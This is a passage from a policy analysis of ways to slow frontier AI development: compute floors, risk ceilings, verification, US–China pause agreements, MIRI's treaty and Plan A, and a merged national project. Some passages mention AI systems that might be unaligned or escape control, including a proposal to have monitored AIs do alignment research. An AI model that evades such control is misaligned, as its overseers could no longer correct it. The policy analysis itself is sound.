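3. A developer that put all its compute into safety research would gain 0.236 units a month, so it would need 17.2 months.
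4. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30. The developer can therefore keep both promises only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of what Gan assumes.

Below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises. Reaching 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the models.

Gan proposes a "learn, then replay" rule, which puts all compute on safety research for a year, then replays the full-speed path with all the spare compute still on safety. This rule meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times what Gan assumes. No rule can meet both below 0.57, and whether another rule could do so between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

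At a productivity of 0.69, learning and replaying leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in Gan's main scenario. It also causes the 30 months without service for customers and the 13 percent loss over five years described earlier. A regulator with better evidence about safety research could impose a smaller loss. If productivity is certain to be at least as high as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss has 7.5 months of learning. Afterwards, the developer uses 21 percent of its compute for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk is again 8 percent.

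The minimum productivity depends on the other inputs. If a rival could catch up in 8.4 months, the time estimated from Gan's equations for China with a ninth of America's compute, the tighter deadline would raise the minimum from 0.57 to about 0.65. If full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum would fall to about 0.35.

Learning first also works much less well if the lessons do not carry over to later models. When half of the knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff period, "learn, then replay" requires 2.2 times the minimum productivity for any rule, instead of 1.21 times.

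A ceiling on the hazard is a weak guarantee even if everybody obeys it. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent. "Learn, then replay" does much better only because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan points out that limiting the total hazard over the whole period would control the probability directly, but would require just as much safety knowledge.

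### When a rival keeps racing

The deadline treats the rival as a date by which the leader must finish. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan includes the rival's own development and the danger from its models. A risk ceiling then makes things worse for the world even though it makes the leader safer. If the rival is left out, the ceiling lowers the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag lowers it to 68 percent. With the rival racing, the probabilities are:

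| Rule for the leader | Catastrophe from leader's AI | Catastrophe from rival's AI | Total | Total if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on models used in research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Compute floors, 5% for capability research | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Compute floors, 0.85% for capability research | 4% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
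| 25% of compute for safety, no slowdown | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |

Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

The ceiling and the lag both slow the leader late in the takeoff period. At full speed, the leader reaches the ceiling only in month 13.1, when its models are already very capable. It then slows sharply while the rival keeps going. The rival nearly catches up at a high level of capability, having made safety progress at only half the leader's normal rate, and the world faces two very dangerous developers for much longer. At the closest point under the ceiling, the rival could catch a halted leader in 1.5 months, compared with at least 4.5 months under the 5 percent floors.

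Compute floors spread the delay over the whole takeoff period. The leader moves slowly from the start, so the rival has less to copy, and both spend more of the extra time with weaker models. The floors also raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of the leader's compute. Reducing capability research to 2.5 percent lowers total risk to 57 percent on its own, as does adding the safety compute. Together, they lower it to 41 percent.

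Slowing down further would not help in this scenario. If the leader uses only 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research, it barely stays ahead, its takeoff lasts 47 months, and nearly all the danger comes from the rival.

These rankings assume that the danger ends when either country finishes. If it lasts until both have finished, the 5 percent floors lower the risk only from 99 to 86 percent, and the very slow version does better. The comparison also tests only one version of each rule for the leader. Gan's 21-month lag is far longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, so the result does not show that Amodei's waiting period would be harmful. It does show that a waiting period should not replace early safety work, and that the rule becomes riskier if the rival can keep racing while the leader waits.

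### Whether to wait until a model looks dangerous

Amodei's proposed law would let the government block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. Lifland thinks the government should have this power, but he has more confidence in limits on research compute. Westover, writing for the same organisation as Lifland, argues that safety cases are currently the wrong way to control the pace of AI development.

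One of Westover's objections to commitments to stop once a model fails a test is that they make companies stop too late. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. A company that continued at full speed until its next model failed the test would also have developed methods that others could steal and use, even if it never released the model. Its promise to stop later would also do less to persuade other countries than slowing down now.

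Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgments while companies and politicians pressed them to let development continue. He expects they would approve dangerous models, and that the approval would make the companies look more responsible than they were. He also worries about favouritism towards particular companies, and about stopping development for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

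Gan's numbers support the concerns about timing. His risk ceiling has no effect for the first 13 months of the takeoff period, then requires a delay of one year or four, depending on how productive safety research is. A regulator could constrain developers earlier by requiring safety cases for less capable models, but judging those safety cases would still be a problem.

Rules that ignore the danger of individual models could let one company train a model it can't control while staying within a 15 percent cap, and make another hold back a model that was safe. This is why, in August, Lifland and colleagues described a monthly risk limit as their best guess at the ideal system. Companies would have a reason to adopt a method that was safer but ten times less efficient, since it would lower their estimated risk. They could also move faster when they had good evidence of safety, and use the better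 models to help with safety research. But the group warned that the system would need a lot of preparation and would be vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to do first. Westover would start with a limit on research compute, a six-month lag on the models used in research, or both, while developing better risk assessment. Gan's finding about late delay is a reason to prefer the compute limit, especially if China does not slow down. Amodei would introduce the waiting period and the power to block models in the same law. A compute limit does not eliminate the need for safety cases, because even a company that slowed down early would need somebody to stop it if a particular model proved too dangerous.

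### Speed limits and combinations

The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) also wants to combine several approaches. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* divides them into input limits, safety gates, and speed limits that cap progress over a given period. He thinks lasting control of the pace will require all three in sequence.

Leicht opposes a pause because he thinks development would later resume in a worse position. He favours pacing because institutions adapt slowly. Legislators can take longer to pass a law than a company takes to produce its next model, and companies may still be repairing the weaknesses that one model exposed when an openly available model of similar ability appears. A slower pace would give legislators and companies time to respond, even without new government safety requirements.

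He expects the United States to slow AI development soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good method, he thinks politicians will choose a blunt one, such as closing a laboratory or banning new models. Pacing might therefore appeal even to people who want rapid progress, because it could prevent a much harsher response later. This argument depends on his political forecast, and opponents could equally argue that a mild restriction would make a harsh one easier to introduce.

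Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he doubts they would be hard to get around. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more compute from research to serving customers, the kind of shift compute floors would require. Leicht notes that cynics might say Meta is better at selling products than at research breakthroughs. Such a company would lose less than its competitors if all of them had to shift compute this way.

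If researchers found much better methods, a company under input limits could still make rapid progress with 5 percent of its compute. A speed limit would address this by limiting capability gains directly, but those gains are hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues suggest using a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They would include private tests, so that companies could not train for them, and let outsiders test unreleased models. The government could then raise the compute floors if capabilities rose too fast.

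Theory offers some support for adjusting the limit. Gan cites a finding by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) that regulators can best protect against the worst case with a speed limit that adapts as people learn about a technology's dangers. No other policy guarantees a better result under the least favourable learning process. But the regulator in their model is uncertain about how people discover the dangers, while the regulator in Gan's is uncertain about how well research reduces them. Their result therefore does not show that an adaptive limit could keep both of Gan's promises when safety research is unproductive.

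### What auditors would have to verify

Nearly all these rules require reliable information about how companies use their compute. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly publish this information and that independent auditors check it. Lifland argues that the auditors have to establish both that the records cover all the company's compute and that each part of it does what the company says. Otherwise, an audit could miss a whole data centre, or count every data centre without showing what ran inside them.

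The company would first log details of each job, such as the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, since a new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example, the company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent to serve customers, and 4 percent each for monitoring misuse and for research that does not improve capabilities. Another 7 percent is idle.

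The hardest part is deciding what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to pass off capability research as safety research, but much useful safety work could then fall under the cap and compete with ordinary capability research for the permitted compute.

The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests publishing the results every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen.

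The auditors' task would differ from rule to rule:

| Rule | What auditors must verify |
|---|---|
| Pause with all compute for customers | No compute trains or improves models |
| Research cap or compute floors | The total amount of compute and the share for each use |
| Waiting period | Which models the company uses for AI research, including models it has released and models from other companies |
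| Approval before training | No training run takes place outside the recorded compute |
| Monthly risk limit | The risk itself, and where AI is automating research |
| Safety case | The promised safeguards operate wherever the model runs |

A pause is the simplest to check, because any training is a violation. A waiting period is harder, because auditors would have to trace which model helped with which piece of research throughout the company. A monthly risk limit is the hardest, because assessors would have to judge how likely the company's models were to cause a catastrophe, and they could not work that out from even accurate compute records.

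Companies could start publishing verified accounts before any law required them to slow down. Larsen and Dean think this would let a company prove to its competitors that it had reduced capability research, which might persuade some of them to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms, this kind of visibility can make a safe pace stable if the danger is great enough and each firm expects the other to slow down too.

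## Slowing together by agreement

If two rivals stop together, each gains time for safety research without falling behind the other. In principle, then, an agreement removes the first-mover problem that makes slowing alone so risky. The problem returns if one of them keeps advancing in secret or if a country outside the agreement keeps developing AI. Scher and colleagues think a deal between only the United States and China would last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, so they want every country to join.

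Gan estimates what an agreement could achieve if both countries kept to it and continued their safety research:

| Length of mutual pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 6.7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

A leader that pauses alone for 12 months lowers the probability to 29 percent, so the agreement adds very little in the first year. The agreement can last longer, though, since the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than a year.

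These figures come from the same takeoff model and again assume that the danger ends when either country finishes. If the danger lasts until both have finished, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 79 percent. A slower takeoff also makes the pause less effective. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the same pause leaves a 26 percent risk.

### The temptation to cheat

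Gan uses a simple game to find out when two governments would keep such an agreement. Each can pause or secretly advance, and its payoff depends on what the other does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split control equally, for 2 each, unless one develops AI while the other pauses. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

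Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 from slowing together. Monitoring can change this, because a country that catches its rival cheating early enough will restart its own development, returning both to 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting while the rival advances would give the country only 0.6.

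If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* on average. This matches the 2.5 from complying when *q* is about 0.32, so a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds this way. But at that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the price Gan assumes, spending that much gives at most a 49 percent chance of timely detection at the start of the pause. A 90 percent chance would cost more than three times the gain from cooperating. A government that wanted near certainty would therefore refuse to sign, even though much weaker monitoring would deter its rival.

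All the payoffs and costs in the game are assumed, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The game's risks of 10 and 40 percent are also much closer together than those in the takeoff model. With the takeoff model's risks, a race at the start of the pause would be so deadly that a leader who caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to race would therefore be empty, and no amount of monitoring would help. After 6.1 months, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement would still hold only until month 10.4. If the danger at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation would be worth so little that it would fail almost at once.

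### Why time runs out

The response window is the time a country has to act after its rival begins to cheat, before the rival's gain is decisive. Gan sets the window for responding to a cheating follower equal to the follower's catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but the window shrinks:

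| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | What is left of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

With less time to catch a cheat, inspectors need to find evidence faster, which costs more. Cooperation stops being worthwhile once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. How long it lasts depends heavily on the assumptions:

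| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in an open race | 10.8 |
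| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the agreement more valuable and so reduces the temptation to break it. With cheaper monitoring, the 31.8-month limit comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months. Beyond that limit, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

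The main example may be too optimistic about China. If China's catch-up time starts at 8.4 months, as estimated earlier from its share of compute, Gan's equations and payoffs imply that the agreement would work for only about five months. An agreement long enough to be useful would then require cheaper monitoring.

The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of these dates. In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so a freeze on chips would stop the shrinking. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader but still finish the takeoff second, provided that the leader restarted on schedule after 36 months. A shorter window therefore matters only if the follower could gain something from its temporary lead, such as by launching a cyberattack.

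Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors may learn. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A treaty on AI would therefore need inspections that show how a country uses its chips without revealing too much else.

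### Two designs for an agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The AI Futures Project followed in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. Its makers expect superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes and would delay it to 2040. The proposals share the aim of getting both countries to stop racing, but they restrict different things:

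| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No training runs above 10^24 operations; runs above 10^22 need approval | A rising ceiling on capability, then a pause from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts |
| Chips | Clusters larger than 16 H100s must be in monitored facilities | Nearly all chips go to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect |
| Research | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Companies publish their methods, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use |
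| Exit | After a long record of success in alignment research, possibly decades later | Around 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved |
| Cheating | Sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt the project | Each country can destroy the other's compute |

MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster would be strict, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls. People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

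Under Plan A, the two countries would station auditors in chip factories and find existing chips from sales records, power use and other evidence. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan's makers expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They think the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. Existing companies would keep training models in these data centres, and people everywhere could use the results.

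Both proposals are more plausible for data centres than for all uses of AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some international agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A country might let foreign inspectors count chips in a civilian data centre but refuse to let them examine its drones.

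MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about research. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop it because better methods could eventually make small, hidden clusters dangerous. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they would ban, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Inspectors at approved training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods as evidence of banned research.

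Plan A would instead require companies to publish their discoveries. A company gains less from a discovery it has to share, and publication lets outsiders judge whether its models are safe. The joint body would also steer companies towards improving models by using more chips rather than new ideas, since chips are easier to control.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that this would let researchers find and publish a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The reader wanted officials from both countries to supervise the research and keep it secret. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know any such method, and either could use it without the other noticing. Secrecy would keep the method from everybody else, but the agreement would survive only if both governments were afraid to use it. This is a strong argument against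 relying on secrecy alone, though publishing the method would be dangerous for the same reason.

They also disagree about using advanced AI to solve alignment. During Plan A's pause, vast numbers of AIs about as capable as top human experts would work on the problem inside secured data centres, monitored by people and other AIs. Scher and colleagues consider this an "irresponsible gamble", because those AIs might not be aligned or controllable, and would halt development before such systems exist. If the AIs can't be controlled, Plan A creates much of the danger it is meant to prevent, but if they can, the treaty Scher and colleagues propose gives up the most productive safety researchers available.

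### What happens if it collapses

Plan A estimates that its agreement has only about an even chance of holding. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who refers to "our" modelling gives a secret project a 10 percent chance of surpassing top experts undetected before 2040. This is partly because the project would have about one thirtieth of the compute that leading developers had before the deal. On these estimates, open collapse is a much bigger threat than successful cheating.

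Collapse of the agreement could be very dangerous because of the compute overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 under Plan A, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Progress that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. Either way, governments would have very little time to react.

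Methods that the joint body had banned after they were published would add to the overhang from chips, because a country that left the agreement could immediately use them all. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first because it feared that another would.

Plan A would respond to cheating by letting each side destroy the other's data centres, but Forethought doubts that this would work. An intelligence explosion that took days might finish before anyone confirmed the violation. The cheat could also copy its model elsewhere before losing its data centres. Most importantly, a government might not want to carry out the threat if that meant losing its own compute. Each side would also have to destroy the other's factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, which would destroy much of both economies.

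How much this objection matters depends on the risk without an agreement. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it faster adds little risk. If the current path carries only a 10 percent risk because a chip shortage would prevent an explosion, Plan A could greatly increase the risk by removing the shortage.

Forethought suggests starting with a freeze on chips and a slow improvement in methods. Governments could add chips later if that seemed safer, but persuading countries to scrap existing data centres would be very hard. Starting this way would also stop Gan's clock. The drawbacks are that better methods can leak to secret projects, and that capability gains from larger models may be easier to monitor than gains from new designs. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but being able to change course is a good reason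 to begin with the freeze.

Slower growth in compute would help Plan A even without a freeze. From 2034, its compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. But publishing all research would make the two countries more equal, which shortens the time to respond. If they were equal in capability and compute, and a lead worth 12 months of progress were decisive, Gan's formula would give about 31 months of cooperation at Plan A's growth rate, compared with 12.4 months at the rate in his example. Both are well short of the planned five-year pause, so Plan A would need cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation than Gan assumes.

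MIRI's treaty could also release an overhang, because countries would keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out of the treaty quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this so that people could keep using existing AI and more governments might agree to the treaty.

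### Enforcement and political power

Bostrom warns that governments might build a powerful apparatus of control to enforce a pause, which could move the world toward totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, development could continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate, and the agreement would mainly restrain people who obey it.

Enforcement might have to go as far as MIRI's treaty, under which authorities would search for existing chips, restrict what scientists could study and keep track of researchers. How much further they would have to go depends on how quickly training methods improve. At the threefold annual rate, a model that takes 16 H100s to train today would need fewer than one within three years. At Patel and Han's slower rate, it would still need about four, which would give inspectors more time.

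Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of some nuclear research. The treaty could limit abuse through multilateral oversight and narrow legal powers.

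This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its builders could control it. It is less convincing to people who expect slow progress, because in their view the extra surveillance wouldn't avert any imminent danger. Oversight by several countries might also fail to protect citizens from their own government, since an inspector who checks that China isn't training a banned model has no particular reason to object if China uses the same rules to silence a scientist.

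An agreement would also change the balance of power between countries. Before the deal in Plan A, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute and China has 8 percent. By 2040 the United States has 35 percent and China has 20 percent, and publication has removed most of America's advantage in methods. Forethought worries that if the agreement collapsed and a race followed, China could win, and a single dictator might then control the world.

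However, China may not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind. Mowshowitz discusses critics who think China would insist on equality and the United States on superiority, which might leave no deal that both would accept. In Gan's game, if the leader could expect only 45 percent of control in an open race, cooperation would last until month 25.7, because the follower would have more to gain from keeping the agreement. Concessions to China could make an agreement more stable for the same reason, but they would leave the United States worse off if the agreement failed.

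### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also fears that a brief pause could turn into a permanent ban. Each time the planned date for resuming arrived, officials might decide to wait a little longer. People in power are seldom very old or very sick, so they might always have less to gain from an early launch than the people who would die waiting. He thinks this is most likely under a tightly enforced global agreement, since development could not continue anywhere else.

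Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He observed that moratoriums on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become lasting bans, as happened with human cloning. He thought an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one, and that campaigning for a pause in general could make an indefinite one more likely.

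Supporters of a long halt answer that nobody knows how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, so they want an agreement that can last decades but that leaders can end earlier. Their conditions for lifting it include broad agreement that alignment methods work, strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are sensible, but they are vague enough that an opponent of AI could always say they have not been met.

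Plan A has a target date but allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. It argues against a permanent pause mainly on the grounds that it would fall apart and give secret projects more time. Alexander points to nuclear agreements. The START treaties lasted for decades before Russia suspended participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. These examples suggest that a permanent pause is more likely to collapse than to last, although a ban on AI might last longer if companies and researchers had moved on to other work.

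The rules for ending an agreement determine whether the greater danger is an indefinite pause or a race. If both governments have to approve a restart, either can prolong the pause, but if each can leave when it wants, either can start a race. A fixed end date prevents a permanent ban, but both countries might spend the last months preparing to race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for lacking decision procedures, a gap that would matter most if the two countries disagreed about whether it was safe to continue.

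Bostrom is more favourable to a short pause if the United States and China are close in AI capability when dangerous systems are about to appear. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Such a pause would need a much smaller system of control and give Gan's clock less time to run, but it would also give safety researchers far less time than MIRI thinks they need.

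### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made some progress towards cooperation, but far less than either proposal calls for. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI as well as the channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

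They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that, according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this commitment.

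None of these reported commitments limits training, chips or research, or lets either country inspect the other. A promise about military decisions would be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, because inspectors would need to know how armed forces use AI in practice. The incident channel could still help, because a government that learns of an accident quickly is less likely to mistake it for an attack or a secret breakthrough.

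Governments could prepare for a stronger agreement before they are ready to sign one. MIRI's plan starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Lifland and colleagues would start with US rules and extend them to other countries as early as possible. Harack recommends developing verification methods now so that verification later costs less and reveals fewer secrets. In Gan's game, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation by about a year, more than any other improvement he tests in the main example.

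## Putting development in a single project

Governments that sign an agreement on AI remain rivals and have to keep checking on each other. Merging developers would remove some of the competition instead of restraining it, and the United States could merge its own companies without China's consent.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having several competing Western developers with having a single project that works closely with the US government. A merger would end competition among Western developers, pool their chips and researchers, and put the most valuable models behind one set of defences. It would also tie AI development more closely to the state and remove the rivals best placed to expose the project's mistakes. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

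### Competition at home

A merged project would have no domestic competitor. In Gan's racing model, a single developer is as willing to accept delay as three developers under a common rule, so if the merger changed nothing else, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. A foreign rival makes the benefit smaller. Suppose four American companies are racing one equally strong Chinese company. Merging the four cuts the number of racers from five to two, and the probability falls only from 81 to 53 percent, provided that the merged project is no stronger than its rival.

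The first result supports regulation as much as a merger, since a common rule achieves the same reduction. Forethought thinks regulation could feasibly prevent the worst effects of racing between Western companies. It also expects competition to improve safety in some ways, because companies have reason to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research to seem more responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove these incentives, and teams inside the merged project might still race each other.

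Supporters of a merger doubt that competition improves safety much. Companies have copied one another's safety policies, but an alignment method that also improved products would be a valuable trade secret. Governments may also fail to regulate the companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, a government that is unwilling or unable to regulate several companies well might not run a single project well. Forethought similarly argues that either arrangement needs a competent government to go well.

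### A longer lead over China or a faster race

Pooling American compute could speed up American research and lengthen the country's lead, which would let the project slow down later without being overtaken. The simple catch-up model used earlier for a halted leader gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose five equal American companies merge, so that the project has five times as much compute as each had before. Under Gan's square-root rule, the project works about 2.2 times as fast. China starts six months behind and makes a fifth of its progress through its own research. After six months, the position is as follows:

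| | US progress, in months at the old pace | US lead, in months at the old pace | Months China needs to catch up if the US then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Single project | 13.4 | 11.1 | 16 |
| Single project, and China doubles the speed of its own research | 13.4 | 10.3 | 11 |

The merger lets the United States pause for four months longer, but it also makes dangerous models arrive more than seven months sooner. This trade is worthwhile only if a month of safety research with advanced models is worth almost two months with earlier ones. Bostrom's advice to hurry to the threshold and then wait depends on a similar judgment.

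If China responds by doubling the speed of its own research, the merger slightly shortens the possible pause. Under the square-root rule, China would need about four times as much research compute to do this. It could get some of this compute by merging its own developers and taking chips away from customers, but it might not get enough.

Forethought expects China to speed up, and gives other reasons the American lead might not grow. A large project could be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. But better security could preserve the lead by limiting what China can steal.

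A longer lead also reduces risk only if the project uses it to slow down. Politicians who had justified a national project as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause while the project was winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American project that declared such a race could push China into it. Both points are political judgments, and no one can test China's reaction to a merger in advance.

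### The Manhattan Project comparison

Supporters of a national project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

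*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for such a project are also reasons not to start it. The paper criticises the argument that the United States has to build superintelligence before China because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. To give that advantage, superintelligence would have to increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for instance by letting one state destroy another's missiles before launch.

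Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers:

- **War.** China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves.
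- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. The sudden growth in capability that makes the advantage decisive would leave little time to correct mistakes.
- **The end of democracy.** Whoever controlled a system powerful enough to dominate other countries could use it at home as well.

They conclude that states would race only if they expected others to race. This is a strong reply to people who want a national project because they expect it to bring lasting dominance. It is weaker against those who want one to improve security or end competition between American companies, because neither goal requires a decisive advantage.

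The agreement Katzke and Futerman propose to avoid the race may be harder to verify than they think. They expect inspectors to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI easily, but developers use the same chips, and often the same models, to serve customers and to do research.

American leaders backed the original Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and it tested its first bomb two months later. An AI project might likewise continue after the threat that justified it has ended.

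### One set of defences

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It could also rely on the government's help against foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need this help too.

The number of targets matters because a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose China has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If three companies had equally good models, China might have to divide its effort, leaving it only a one-in-three chance against each. Its chance of at least one success would still be 70 percent.

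Forethought gives several reasons why a merged project could be less secure than separate companies. It would be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and begin before its defences were ready. Merging would remove duplicate security systems, but a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. The government could also protect several companies or require them to meet strict standards. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would do more to keep models away from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the resources to keep trying and the strongest reason to do so.

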